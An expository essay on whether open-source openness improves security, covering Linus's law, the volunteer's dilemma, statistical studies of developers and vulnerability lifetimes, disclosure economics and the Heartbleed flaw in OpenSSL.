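# What Open-Source Software History Shows About Volunteer Security Labor

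## The many-eyes claim and what it assumes

Open-source software, such as the Linux operating system and the Firefox web browser, is software whose source code, the text that programmers write, anyone may read, change and redistribute. Advocates have long argued that this openness makes software more secure because many people will read the code and one of them will notice what is wrong with it. The argument depends on volunteers, whom a project does not employ and cannot instruct. Judging how far a project can rely on their help therefore requires looking at their labor as much as at the code.

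A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break a program's security, and a CVE (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is its entry in the public catalog. Most bugs, such as a menu that opens in the wrong place, are not vulnerabilities, but a missing check that lets a stranger read passwords from a server's memory is.

Maintainers are the people with authority to accept changes into a project and publish its releases; everyone else can only propose changes. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process at Mozilla, which develops Firefox. An author submits a change, one or more reviewers comment on it or approve it, the author revises it if necessary, and the approved change enters the shared code. Programmers call the original project "upstream" because other people's copies and products take their code from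 it. A fix made upstream has no effect on those copies until someone applies it to them.

A volunteer is a contributor who isn't paid for the work in question, while a company-paid contributor does it as part of a job. The same person can be both. An engineer who is paid to maintain a database and reviews a compression library unpaid in their free time is a volunteer on the library.

### A maxim about debugging

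The best-known form of the argument is a sentence from the programmer Eric Raymond's essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997): "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Raymond named it Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux; it is also called the many-eyes claim. The essay's chapter *Release Early, Release Often* also contains a longer version. Given "a large enough beta-tester and co-developer base", people will quickly pin down nearly any problem, and the fix will be "obvious to someone". (Beta-testers are users who try out unfinished versions.) Unlike the slogan, this version allows for exceptions and requires people who can change the code as well as people who can notice problems. Torvalds told Raymond that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands and fixes it, and that he considered finding it the harder part.

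Raymond wanted to explain how a large, loosely organized group could debug Linux. In the early 1990s, Torvalds sometimes released new versions of the kernel, the core of the operating system, more than once a day, even though they contained bugs. The conventional view was that such groups could not build complex software. Under Brooks's law, adding programmers to a late project makes it later, because n programmers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk: 45 pairs for ten people, 4,950 for a hundred. Raymond answered that people hunting bugs hardly need to talk to one another. A "halo" of testers and occasional contributors, often in the hundreds, works in parallel and reports to a small core of typically one to three developers. He argued that when a complicated bug has many symptoms, a crowd investigating them all at once will find the cause sooner than a few more skilled people investigating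 them in turn, because someone in the crowd will happen to start with the symptom that is easiest to trace.

This account fits bugs that users notice. A user whose machine crashes has a symptom to report and a reason to complain, and more users will trigger the crash in more ways. Many vulnerabilities cause no trouble in years of ordinary use because only an input that no honest user would send triggers them. Extra users do little to expose such a flaw, so somebody has to look for it. The essay has a numbered lesson about security, but it concerns Raymond's refusal to encrypt the passwords that his mail program, fetchmail, kept in a settings file. He reasoned that encryption would have given only a false sense of safety, since anyone able to read the file could also recover the password.

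Others applied the maxim to security. Red Hat, which sells Linux, commissioned a paper from the firm TruSecure with a section on the "many eyeballs" theory that an operating system is more secure "when you can inspect the code". A Microsoft employee quoted that passage on the company's security blog and replied that being able to inspect code does not mean that anyone inspects it. Microsoft competed with Linux, and the employee also praised Microsoft's own testing in the post, but the objection does not depend on who makes it. The employee conceded that the claim is probably true if qualified people really do go through all of the code intending to find and fix security problems.

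### Seven steps from reading to repair

Finding a flaw is only one step in security labor, and a user is safe from that flaw only when the last step is complete.

| Step | What has to happen | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Someone examines the code that contains the flaw | Anyone |
| Recognize | The reader sees that an attacker could exploit it | Anyone with the skill |
| Report | The finder tells the maintainers | The finder |
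| Triage | Someone decides whether the report describes a real vulnerability and how urgent it is | Usually maintainers |
| Fix | Someone writes a correction and a maintainer accepts it | Anyone can write it; only maintainers can accept it |
| Release | A maintainer publishes a corrected version | Maintainers |
| Install | Users, and companies whose products contain the code, adopt the new version | Users and those companies |

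Linus's law covers the second step and part of the fifth. It claims that someone will recognize the problem and that someone will see how to correct it. It assumes the first step, because "enough eyeballs" is the maxim's condition. It leaves out what a finder does next. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard practice of responsible disclosure, in which the finder gives the software's owner time to correct the flaw before publishing the details, but notes that a finder can sell to the black market instead. The maxim also doesn't address triage, release or installation.

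These omissions matter because the probabilities of success at each step multiply. Suppose that someone is certain to recognize a flaw, and that each of the five later steps succeeds nine times in ten. The flaw then disappears from a given user's machine only 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power), however many readers are added. More readers could even lower that figure, because all their reports go to the same one to three people in the core, and Raymond himself called skilled attention the only really limiting resource. He thought open code would spare that attention, because a tester who can point to the faulty line saves the developer a search. Good reports do save that time, but when a tester confidently and wrongly blames a particular line, a maintainer still has to spend time refuting the report.

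### The arithmetic of independent readers

The crowd's contribution to the first two steps has a simple mathematical form. Let n people read the code, each with probability p of spotting a particular flaw, and let their successes be independent, meaning that one reader's failure tells nothing about the next reader's chances. All of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one finds it with probability

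1 − (1 − p)^n.

Ten readers who each have a 5% chance of finding a flaw will together find it about 40% of the time. Two experts who each have a 50% chance will find it 75% of the time. Matching them takes about 27 of the weaker readers, and a hundred would find the flaw 99.4% of the time. In a sense, then, the formula supports Linus's law, because enough readers will almost certainly find any flaw as long as p is above zero. But n counts only people who read the code, and p may be tiny. *Review by many eyes does not always prevent buggy code*, an article by a security architect who firmly prefers open source to proprietary software, calls the many-eyes view a myth on both counts. It argues that there are now so many projects that publishing code no longer draws readers, and that few people are qualified to judge specialized code such as cryptography.

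The many-eyes claim depends most on the assumption that readers find flaws independently. Programmers learn from the same textbooks, trust the same well-known libraries and skip the same tedious files, so they can miss the same flaws. Suppose that half of all flaws are of a kind that nobody in the pool would recognize, and that each reader has a 10% chance of spotting any of the others. Each reader's average chance is then 5%. Ten readers would find a flaw 33% of the time, compared with 40% if each had an independent 5% chance of finding any flaw. A hundred readers would find it 50% of the time instead of 99.4%, and a million would do no better. Shared blind spots therefore limit what a crowd can find, and the shortfall grows with the number of readers.

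Differences between readers, however, improve a group's chance of finding a flaw. Suppose nine of ten readers have no chance of seeing a certain flaw and the tenth has a 50% chance. Together they find it half the time, while ten identical readers with the same average chance of 5% find it 40% of the time. Raymond had this in mind in *Release Early, Release Often* when he credited the crowd's success to its members' different habits and tools. A new tester may not make the deepest bug any simpler, but may bring the one toolkit that suits it. A project's chance of finding flaws therefore depends on how many different kinds of reader it attracts.

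Bug bounty programs, in which organizations pay outsiders for the flaws they report, provide some evidence for this. Maillart and colleagues studied 35 of them on the platform HackerOne. Each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one program, with each further discovery less likely than the last, but the total found grew faster than the number of researchers taking part. They read this as support for the theory that every newcomer brings a different mix of skills and mindset. Programs with more bugs to find may also attract more researchers, however, so the added researchers may not explain the whole increase. The study also found that discoveries fell off with time t since a program's launch roughly as 1/t^0.4, so that the rate after ten weeks was about 40% of the rate after one. Researchers left for newly launched programs even though later finds paid better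 on average. If paid researchers move on to newer programs, it would be odd to assume that volunteers keep looking for bugs in a twenty-year-old library.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The formula treats the number of readers as given. In practice each person decides whether to read, and the decision may depend on how many others could do it instead. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this kind of decision as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Everyone in a group of n people receives a benefit b if at least one of them acts, and each person who acts bears a cost c, which is smaller than b. A person would act if they knew that nobody else would, and stay out if they knew that somebody else would. If everyone waits for someone else to act, nobody receives the benefit.

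The game has lopsided solutions in which one person always acts and the rest never do, but strangers who cannot talk have no means of settling who that person is. Theorists therefore concentrate on the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which everyone acts with the same probability v and nobody would gain by changing it. For people to be willing to leave the matter to chance, acting and waiting must be worth the same to them. Acting is worth b − c for certain. Waiting is worth b multiplied by the chance that at least one of the other n − 1 people acts:

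b − c = b × [1 − (1 − v)^(n − 1)].

This simplifies to (1 − v)^(n − 1) = c/b. The chance that all n people wait is (1 − v)^n, which is therefore

(c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

If the cost of acting is half the benefit, the chance that nobody acts is 25% in a group of two and about 46% in a group of ten. Each person's probability of acting drops from 50% to about 7%. The expected number of volunteers falls from 1 to 0.74 and levels off near 0.69 as the group grows. A project may therefore have ten thousand potential readers while the actual n in the detection formula stays below one.

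The risk depends on the cost of acting, c, relative to the benefit, b, because the chance of failure never rises above c/b. In *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, Guha (2020) considers a cost that is a tenth of the benefit, in which case a group of ten fails less than 8% of the time. The game may well understate the risk for a security audit, because it assumes that every member would do the job if nobody else could. Reading a large library carefully can take weeks, and the benefit to most individual users is worth much less than that. When c is greater than b, nobody acts, whatever the size of the group.

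### Telling the two models apart

As the pool of potential readers grows, a flaw becomes less likely to survive in the model with independent readers, but somewhat more likely to survive in the volunteer's dilemma, because there the chance that nobody looks goes up.

Individuals can do less in larger groups without the group failing more often. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) reports laboratory experiments with groups of various sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but cases in which nobody volunteered became rarer, contrary to the theory. Guha reviews several other experiments with the same outcome and suggests that some people always prepare for the worst case, so they act whenever inaction might leave them with nothing.

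Others may like being the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) told groups of students and other subjects that one member had missed out on a $10 bonus, and that any of the rest could give up a small sum so that member would get it.

Between 15% and 36% of subjects, depending on the cost and on whether donors got public credit, volunteered as soon as they could, showing that they prefer to do the good deed themselves. Bergstrom and his coauthors suggest such people as an explanation for Linux and Wikipedia. Even at 15%, a group of ten includes at least one of them 80% of the time, by the same arithmetic as the detection formula. When the cost of helping anonymously rose from $1 to $4, the share of subjects who would not help even as the only possible donor rose from 21% to 40%.

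A field experiment comes closer to real work. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people online to rate user comments for hate speech, then asked for volunteers to rate another batch. A single volunteer was enough to earn the whole team a bonus. Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Group size mattered only when the experimenters told workers that the extra ratings served no purpose beyond the bonus. Security work does have a purpose, so this counts in favor of the many-eyes claim. But the task was short, and every worker had just shown that they could do it.

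Evidence from software companies is mixed. At Meta, programmers can ask a whole team to review a change instead of naming a person, and *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation (2023)* reports that this creates a bystander effect, in which each member may assume that a colleague will take it. The company reduced the problem by assigning one of the top three recommended reviewers at random. This fits Diekmann's observation that the game has a definite rational answer only if the players can communicate. At Mozilla, however, Kucera and colleagues compared about 66,000 changes to Firefox and found that those sent to a group led to fewer regressions (changes that break something that used to work), with almost no difference in speed. Both cases involved a known change queued for a defined set of reviewers, but nobody queues ten-year-old code for strangers to review.

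To decide between the independent-reader model and the volunteer's dilemma, researchers would need to compare how long similar flaws last in projects with small and large audiences, and count how many people examined the code for security problems. If actual readers multiply along with potential ones and flaws don't last as long, the independent-reader model is the better guide. The volunteer's dilemma fits better if the audience grows tenfold while the number of serious readers hardly changes. A count of known vulnerabilities can't show which model is right, because a high count may mean either that the code is bad or that many people have looked. Reading also leaves no public trace, so researchers have to use proxies such as the number of people who changed a file.

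The question now matters for AI because some developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, use the same maxim to argue that public release makes AI safer.

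## Statistical studies of reviewers and vulnerabilities

Every accepted change to an open-source project, called a commit, carries a date and the name of the developer who made it. Since the late 2000s, researchers have combined these records with vulnerability databases to ask whether code is safer when more people have worked on it or reviewed it.

### Files that many developers changed

Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams published the best-known of these studies in 2009, on the kernel of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. In 2010 they extended the analysis to the programming language PHP and to Wireshark, a program that records and displays network traffic. Meneely's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011), brings the results together.

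For each file, they counted the developers who had changed it in the 16 months before release (24 months for PHP and Wireshark). They classed the file as vulnerable if it needed a security patch after release. The count stopped at release, so programmers who later repaired a flaw did not inflate it. For the kernel data in *Evaluating a Suite of Developer Activity Metrics as Measures of Security Vulnerabilities* (2008), Meneely and Williams read each defect report by hand and asked the director of Red Hat's security response team to fill gaps in the records.

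In all three projects, the average vulnerable file had more developers and more commits than the average file with no known vulnerability:

| Project | Files studied | Vulnerable files | Developers per file (vulnerable / other) | Commits per file (vulnerable / other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 10,454 | 284 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 14.2 / 4.0 |
| PHP | 776 | 44 | 6 / 1 | 18 / 2 |
| Wireshark | 2,541 | 67 | 6 / 3 | 13 / 4 |

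Of the Linux kernel files that nine or more developers had changed, 44.4% were vulnerable, compared with 2.9% of the rest. The ratio is about 15, though the 2009 paper gave it as 16. Linus's law suggests the opposite, that vulnerable files would have had fewer developers. Meneely's explanation is that having too many developers harms the code, because people who spread their work over many files coordinate badly and overlook things.

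The factor of 15 applies to very few files. Files with nine or more developers accounted for only 9.5% of the kernel's known vulnerable files, or about 27, which implies about 60 such files in total. Lower thresholds are more useful for deciding what to inspect. Files with at least four developers made up about a tenth of all kernel files and included 53% of the known vulnerable ones. Files with at least five developers included 63% of the known vulnerable files in PHP and 58% in Wireshark.

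One of Meneely's measures fits Raymond's view better. He mapped which developers had worked on the same file within a month of each other, then looked for files that connected groups with little other contact. Those files were also more likely to be vulnerable. Meneely took this as a reason for such groups to work together more and benefit from each other's perspectives.

### Busy files attract both developers and flaws

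None of this shows that adding a developer makes a file less secure. A file at the center of a program needs frequent changes, so more people work on it, and each change can introduce a flaw. Suppose that every commit has a 1% chance of introducing a vulnerability, whoever makes it. A file with 4 commits will then be vulnerable about 4% of the time, and a file with 33 commits about 28% of the time. The busier file will probably have more developers too. A researcher who counts only developers will find that files with more of them are more often vulnerable, even though the number of developers has no effect in this example.

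The results from the three projects are consistent with that explanation. Vulnerable kernel files had 2.3 times as many developers as the others, but 3.6 times as many commits. The gap in commits was also wider than the gap in developers in PHP and Wireshark.

Shin, Meneely and colleagues (2011) found that complex code, recent changes and developer activity were associated with vulnerabilities in Firefox and the Red Hat kernel. Since these factors tend to occur together, it is hard to say how much the number of developers matters by itself. Meneely cites a result from an industrial system that suggests it may add little. Elaine Weyuker and her colleagues built a model to predict which 20% of files would have the most faults. The files it selected contained 83.9% of all faults when the model excluded developer information and 84.9% when it included it. These faults were ordinary bugs, however,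 and developer counts might be more useful for predicting vulnerabilities.

The same problem affects comparisons between employers. In a company blog post about bugs in the Linux kernel, Qu (2026) calculated that Intel contributed 8.4% of commits and about 11% of bugs. Qu attributes Intel's share of the bugs to the volume of code it maintains, including large and complex drivers (the code that operates hardware), rather than to poor quality.

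Developer counts are also a poor proxy for the number of people looking for problems, which is what Linus's law is about. The developers in these studies were writing code and may never have read the rest of the file.

### Reviewers in the Chromium project

Chromium, the open-source project on which Google bases Chrome, allows a closer test because its records show who reviewed each change. An analysis of the project covered 159,254 code reviews, 185,948 commits and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. Unfamiliarity between collaborators was also a risk factor. The quality of the readers (p in the detection formula) seems to have mattered more than their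 number (n).

Busyness remains a problem here, and so does how authors choose reviewers. An author who is nervous about a change to the password code may ask four colleagues to review it instead of one. Risky code then has both more reviewers and more vulnerabilities, and adjusting for file size does little to correct for this. The finding on experience is harder to explain this way. If projects send their riskiest changes to reviewers with security experience, those reviewers' files should look worse than average, yet they looked better.

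A case-control design avoids part of the difficulty by comparing reviews that caught a flaw with reviews that missed one. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) used this design on Chromium OS, an operating system built around the browser. Reviewers were more likely to catch the flaw when they and the code's author had often reviewed each other's work, and less likely when the change touched many directories. The finding about shared review history agrees with the earlier finding on familiarity. It is some evidence against the idea that outsiders will notice what insiders missed, though the data do not include outsiders who never took part in a review.

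The Mozilla comparison by Kucera and colleagues is friendlier to groups, but it counted regressions, and many vulnerabilities break nothing.

### Popular projects fix more bugs

The most direct support for Linus's law comes from comparing popular and less popular projects within the same organization on GitHub. Popular projects, defined as those in the top 5% by stars, which users give to projects they like, had a higher share of commits that fix bugs. Among Google's projects, for instance, the share was 27% higher in the popular ones. Google is unlikely to set lower standards for its most visible code, so the better explanation is that a larger audience finds more of the existing bugs.

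Studying projects within one organization is a strength because it removes many differences in staff and habits. But popular projects may also add features faster or accept more code from outsiders, and either would create more bugs to fix. The result also covers bugs of every kind, and it best supports the maxim for faults that users run into on their own, where the maxim was already most plausible.

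The number of known vulnerabilities depends on how much people have searched as well as on how insecure the code is, so files that nobody has examined count as safe. Meneely and Williams knew of 205 vulnerable files in the Red Hat kernel in July 2008 and 284 by February 2010. The release had not changed, so dozens of the files first counted as safe had been vulnerable all along. If security researchers concentrate on the most important files, which are often the most heavily edited, they will find more of the flaws there and make the link between developers and vulnerabilities look stronger than it is.

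*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined a decade of vulnerabilities in open and closed software. It concluded that circumstances outside the software affected the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality did. The surge in reports of AI-found flaws in 2026 is an extreme case, since the number of known flaws jumped when searching for them became easier.

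### How long vulnerabilities last

One way to reduce this bias is to measure how long flaws stay in the code instead of counting them. GitHub reported in 2020 that a vulnerability typically goes undetected for just over four years. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) found a similar figure in the histories of 11 open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. Vulnerabilities lasted an average of 1,501 days, or 4.1 years, from the commit that introduced them to the commit that fixed them, and the median was about three years.

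Dating a fix is easy, but finding the commit that introduced the flaw usually requires someone who understands the code. Alexopoulos and his colleagues had dates from such experts for 1,171 vulnerabilities and estimated the rest from the ages of the lines around each fix. An individual estimate can be badly wrong, but the team confirmed on the vulnerabilities with known dates that the errors largely cancel out in the average.

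The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, the same curve that describes radioactive decay. If T is the average lifetime, the share of flaws still present after time t is

e^(−t/T).

If flaws last 1,501 days on average, the chance that someone fixes a given flaw within the next year is about 22%, however long it has already survived. A small, steady flow of independent readers, each with a small chance of finding the flaw, would produce a curve like this. The many-eyes model therefore fits the shape of the curve, but the rate is low for some of the most widely used software in the world. The true rate is probably even lower, because the data include only flaws that someone eventually found.

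Average vulnerability lifetimes differed widely between projects: 2.1 years in Chromium, 3.0 in the video library FFmpeg, 4.7 in Linux, 7.1 in OpenSSL and 8.7 in the network tool tcpdump. Linux has an enormous audience, yet its vulnerabilities lasted longer than FFmpeg's, so Chromium's large and well-paid audience may not explain its low figure. Lifetimes also tracked the average age of a project's code, and a flaw can't be older than the code that contains it. If developers constantly rewrite a project's code, its vulnerabilities will therefore be short-lived even if nobody searches hard for them.

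Across the whole set, the age of the flaws that developers fix has risen by about 43 days per calendar year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that projects are introducing vulnerabilities at least as fast as they fix them, while the code as a whole gets older, than that developers are removing old flaws faster than they add new ones. In the second case, mostly old flaws would be left to find, so the distribution should have changed shape, with fewer short lifetimes, but it remained exponential.

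They also looked for an effect of fuzzing, in which a program bombards software with unusual inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers became common in open-source projects around 2016 and are best at finding memory errors. In Linux, the lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities followed the same trend as those of other kinds, both before and after fuzzing became common. One reason may be that testers kept improving their tools and so kept finding very old flaws in code they thought they had already covered. This result doesn't show that fuzzing failed, because most bugs that fuzzers find in Linux never receive a CVE.

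Estimates of vulnerability lifetimes depend heavily on the method. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time*, report a median of 308 days for Firefox, while Alexopoulos and his colleagues found a median of 1,082 days for the same browser. Shi's team dated each flaw from the newest line that the fix changed, a choice they call conservative, and their Firefox data began only in 2011. Among 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 GitHub projects, half went unfixed for more than a year. All these figures describe flaws that stayed in public code for a long time, but anyone quoting one should mention how the researchers dated the flaws.

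Shi and his colleagues also compared Firefox with OpenBSD, an operating system with a far smaller community whose developers have long prioritized security. They looked at each project's first nine years and found that vulnerabilities lasted an average of 549 days in Firefox and 1,227 days in OpenBSD. They suggest Firefox's larger developer community as one possible reason, which would support Linus's law. But the comparison is uneven because researchers had until 2020 to discover flaws from OpenBSD's first nine years, which ended in 2007. An OpenBSD flaw could therefore last two decades and still count, while no Firefox flaw in the data could last more than nine years. Firefox also had almost ten times as many known vulnerabilities per line of code, perhaps partly because more people were searching for them.

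### Does finding flaws use them up?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea* (2004), Rescorla questioned whether searching for vulnerabilities makes users safer. He was concerned that publishing a flaw alerts attackers, who can then exploit it against anyone who has not yet installed the fix.

His reasoning can be put as a comparison of costs. Let P be the damage from attacks after a flaw becomes public, and S the damage from secret attacks if criminals find it first. Let r be the chance that criminals would ever have found it if defenders had left it alone. Finding and publishing the flaw costs P. Leaving it alone costs S + P with probability r, because the secret attacks come to light eventually and the public ones follow. Searching therefore pays only if

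r > P / (S + P).

If the two kinds of damage are equal, r has to be above 50%. In a program with thousands of undiscovered flaws, the chance that criminals would find the same one might be much smaller than that. Searching could still be justified if it depleted the supply of flaws, so that each discovery made the next one harder for everyone to find, including attackers. Rescorla looked for evidence of this in vulnerability records and could not rule out that the rate of discovery in a given program stays constant for years. He found no convincing decline in three of the four operating systems he studied.

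Ozment and Schechter checked this with better data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). The database Rescorla used often failed to record that older versions of a program also contained a flaw, which made flaws look newer than they were. Ozment and Schechter traced 140 vulnerabilities through the source history of OpenBSD, covering fifteen versions and seven and a half years. They chose OpenBSD because its developers worked so hard on security that, if even its flaws showed no sign of running out, other systems' flaws presumably would not either.

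"Milk or Wine" found that reports of old vulnerabilities declined. Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already present in the first version studied. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. Only one of seven statistical models fitted well. It put the expected wait between reports at about 20 days at the start and 42 days at the end, and by its estimate people had found about two-thirds of the old flaws by the end of the period.

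Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were searching, because vulnerability reports don't include how many people looked, for how long or with what skill. A loss of interest might therefore explain part of the drop. But 61% of the code in the final version was unchanged from the first, so anyone attacking or defending a current OpenBSD machine still had a reason to study the old code. The drop probably reflects a shrinking supply of vulnerabilities.

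The decline was slow, however. Half of the old flaws that people found took at least 2.6 years to surface, not counting any time they had existed before the release of the first version studied. In *Is open source security a myth*, Guido Schryen writes that this "seems to refute Raymond's argument". That is fair for the longer version of the maxim, according to which people will characterize problems quickly, but the short version doesn't mention speed. OpenBSD is also an unusual test of what a crowd can do, because its own developers had carried out an extensive security audit before the study period began. Much of the credit therefore belongs to a small team that deliberately searched for flaws.

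Later work supports the decline in old code but does not show that flaws are running out overall. Shi and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and found that the density of known vulnerabilities kept falling, as it did in Firefox, but newly written code showed no such improvement. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for its sister project Tomcat. They expected fixes to become rarer as flaws became harder to find, but found no such decline. The results are compatible because Neuhaus and Plattner looked at whole projects, which kept adding code. A team can reduce the flaws in its old code while introducing new ones with every release. Rescorla's doubt is therefore weaker for stable code under sustained scrutiny than for software that changes every few weeks.

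### Open and closed code

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in the early 2000s that, under ideal conditions, publishing source code helps attackers and defenders equally, so open and closed programs end up equally secure.

The argument starts from a result in reliability theory. In a large program whose flaws vary in difficulty, testers find the easy ones first, and after t hours of testing, further work uncovers new flaws at a rate of about K/t, where K is a constant. Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw ten times harder for everyone to find. The defenders' t hours of testing then achieve only as much as t/10 hours would with the source code, so more flaws remain, and an attacker who had the source code would find them at a rate of K/(t/10), or 10K/t. But the attacker doesn't have it either and works ten times more slowly, so the actual rate is K/t,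 the same as if the source had been open. The result is the same for any factor that slows attackers and defenders equally.

The OpenBSD data give some support to the starting point. In the model that fitted Ozment and Schechter's reports, the discovery rate eventually falls as 1/t. The bug bounties that Maillart and colleagues studied showed a slower decline, of about 1/t^0.4, although time since launch is only a rough measure of hours worked.

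Anderson's result is most useful for identifying when openness would matter. A company's own testers can read its source even when outsiders can't, so secrecy may slow attackers more than defenders, which would favor closed code. Openness favors defenders if it attracts testers who would otherwise have stayed away, which is the claim of Linus's law, but it favors attackers if only they read the code. The calculation also assumes that fixes reach users. In an open project, attackers can study a fix as soon as it appears in the public code and target users who haven't installed it yet.

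Direct comparisons have not found either open or closed software to be clearly more secure. Schryen compared published vulnerabilities in 17 widely used open and closed packages, including operating systems, browsers and databases. The two groups did not differ significantly in how severe their vulnerabilities were or in how disclosures developed over time. The speed and completeness of patching depended more on the vendor's or project's policy than on whether the source was open. Seventeen packages are too few to prove that the groups are equal, and, again, which vulnerabilities are published depends on who was searching.

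An earlier comparison favored open source. In 2004 Coverity ran an automatic code analyzer over 5.7 million lines of the Linux kernel and found 985 bugs, or about 0.17 per thousand lines. Government Technology's *Four-Year Analysis Finds Linux Kernel Quality and Security Better than Most Proprietary* reported that the open-source community had already fixed most of them. An analyzer checks every file equally, which human searchers never do. But it recognizes only the kinds of mistakes it was programmed to find, and most of the bugs it flags are not vulnerabilities. The low count may reflect the kernel's general code quality more than how many people had read it for security.

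## Heartbleed: a flaw missed in an underfunded project

The records of Heartbleed, a vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL, are much more detailed than statistics about thousands of flaws, which can't show who read a particular file or why they missed what was wrong with it. When Heartbleed became public in April 2014, some critics said it refuted Linus's law, while others blamed the project's lack of money.

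Other programs use OpenSSL to encrypt traffic, such as that between a browser and an "https" website. It implements the SSL protocol and its successor, TLS. The project began in 1998, and by 2014 the popular web servers Apache and Nginx relied on it. Business Standard's *Heartbleed highlights a contradiction in the web*, a reprint of a New York Times story, lists Amazon, Facebook, Netflix, Yahoo, the FBI and Canada's tax agency among OpenSSL's users. The code also ran in Android phones, home Wi-Fi routers and Pentagon weapons systems.

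### A request that claims more than it sends

OpenSSL's heartbeat feature lets either computer on an encrypted connection check that the other is still there. One computer sends a short message containing some data and a two-byte number giving the data's length, and the other sends the same data back.

Suppose a browser sends the word "ping" and gives its length as 4 bytes. The server replies with "ping". An attacker sends the same word but gives its length as 40,000 bytes. The vulnerable versions of OpenSSL never compared that number with the amount of data that had arrived. They copied "ping" and the next 39,996 bytes of the server's memory into the reply. Those bytes could include other people's passwords or the private key the site uses to prove its identity.

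The largest number that fits into two bytes is 65,535, so one request could extract about 64 kilobytes, and an attacker could keep sending requests. The internet company Cloudflare challenged the public to steal a private key from a test server this way. According to Communications of the ACM, one researcher needed 2.5 million requests and another only 100,000. A few lines of code fixed the flaw by discarding any request whose stated length exceeds the data it contains.

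### Two years in public code

Robin Seggelmann, a German graduate student, wrote the feature and co-authored the technical standard for heartbeats. "I missed validating a variable containing a length," he told the Sydney Morning Herald (quoted in Kobie, 2014, *Heartbleed coder*). Stephen Henson, OpenSSL's only full-time developer, reviewed the change and didn't notice the missing check either. The code entered the project on New Year's Eve 2011 and reached users in version 1.0.1 on March 14, 2012. OpenSSL disclosed the flaw and released a fix on April 7, 2014.

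Heartbleed lasted 828 days from introduction to fix, which is short for OpenSSL. Alexopoulos and his colleagues found that flaws there lasted 7.1 years on average. Given that average, only about 27% would disappear as quickly as Heartbleed did. Heartbleed became famous because it exposed so many sites and anyone could easily exploit it.

*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimated that 24% to 55% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular websites were initially vulnerable, including at least 44 of the top 100. The range is wide because the first scan of the million sites came two days after disclosure, when many had already installed the fix. The upper limit is based on the 60% of HTTPS sites that still supported heartbeats, 91% of which ran affected server software. The lower limit is based on earlier data about support for newer versions of TLS, which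 OpenSSL began supporting in the same release as heartbeats. About 33% of sites supported those versions, and 73% of those sites ran affected software.

Netcraft found heartbeats enabled on 17.5% of the sites in its SSL survey, which accounted for about half a million certificates. The 66% figure that also circulated is the combined market share of Apache and Nginx, and many of those servers didn't offer encryption or ran a version of OpenSSL without the flaw.

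### Two discoveries in twelve days

The flaw went unreported for two years before two groups found it independently within twelve days. Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found it first, on March 21, 2014. He had been going through OpenSSL's SSL code "line by line", according to Kogonuso's *How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug* (2014). After other people found flaws in Apple's encryption code that February and in GnuTLS, another open-source library, in March, Mehta wanted to know what state similar code was in. He gave his first interview about Heartbleed six months after finding the flaw, in Gray and Boileau's *Neel Mehta on Heartbleed, Shellshock*.

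The second discovery came from Codenomicon, a Finnish company that sold security testing tools. Durumeric and colleagues date it to April 2, and Sovanto (2014), in *Heartbleed*, to April 3. The company's research chief told eWEEK that its engineers were improving Safeguard, a feature of their commercial fuzzer. Wheeler (2014) explains in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* that Safeguard first measures how large a program's replies normally are compared with the requests. If a malformed request produces an unusually large reply, Safeguard checks whether the reply contains what looks like leaked memory. This method doesn't need the source code, so Codenomicon could have found the same flaw in a closed program.

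Both finders were doing their jobs. When Evans (2014) announced a full-time Google security research team, he wrote that "interested Googlers" already spent some of their time making the wider internet safer, and gave the discovery of Heartbleed as one result. Google was therefore paying Mehta for the work, although he seems to have chosen OpenSSL himself. He later received $15,000 from a bug bounty set up by Microsoft and Facebook, which he gave to charity. Codenomicon's engineers found the bug while developing a product.

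Linus's law still partly explains Mehta's discovery. Google didn't own OpenSSL, but he could audit it line by line because the source was public. However, he did so because he had seen news of other flaws and his employer gave him the time. This is consistent with what Clark and colleagues concluded, that circumstances outside a program largely determine when people find its flaws.

### Where the chain broke

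Before release, the chain of security labor failed at its second step, recognition. At least two qualified people read the code without seeing the flaw. After release, it is impossible to say whether outsiders didn't read the heartbeat code or read it and missed the flaw too. The Register's *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) suggested that perhaps only Seggelmann and Henson had ever studied the code.

Ordinary use gave no warning, because honest software sends the correct length. Raymond's crowd of testers had no symptom to start from.

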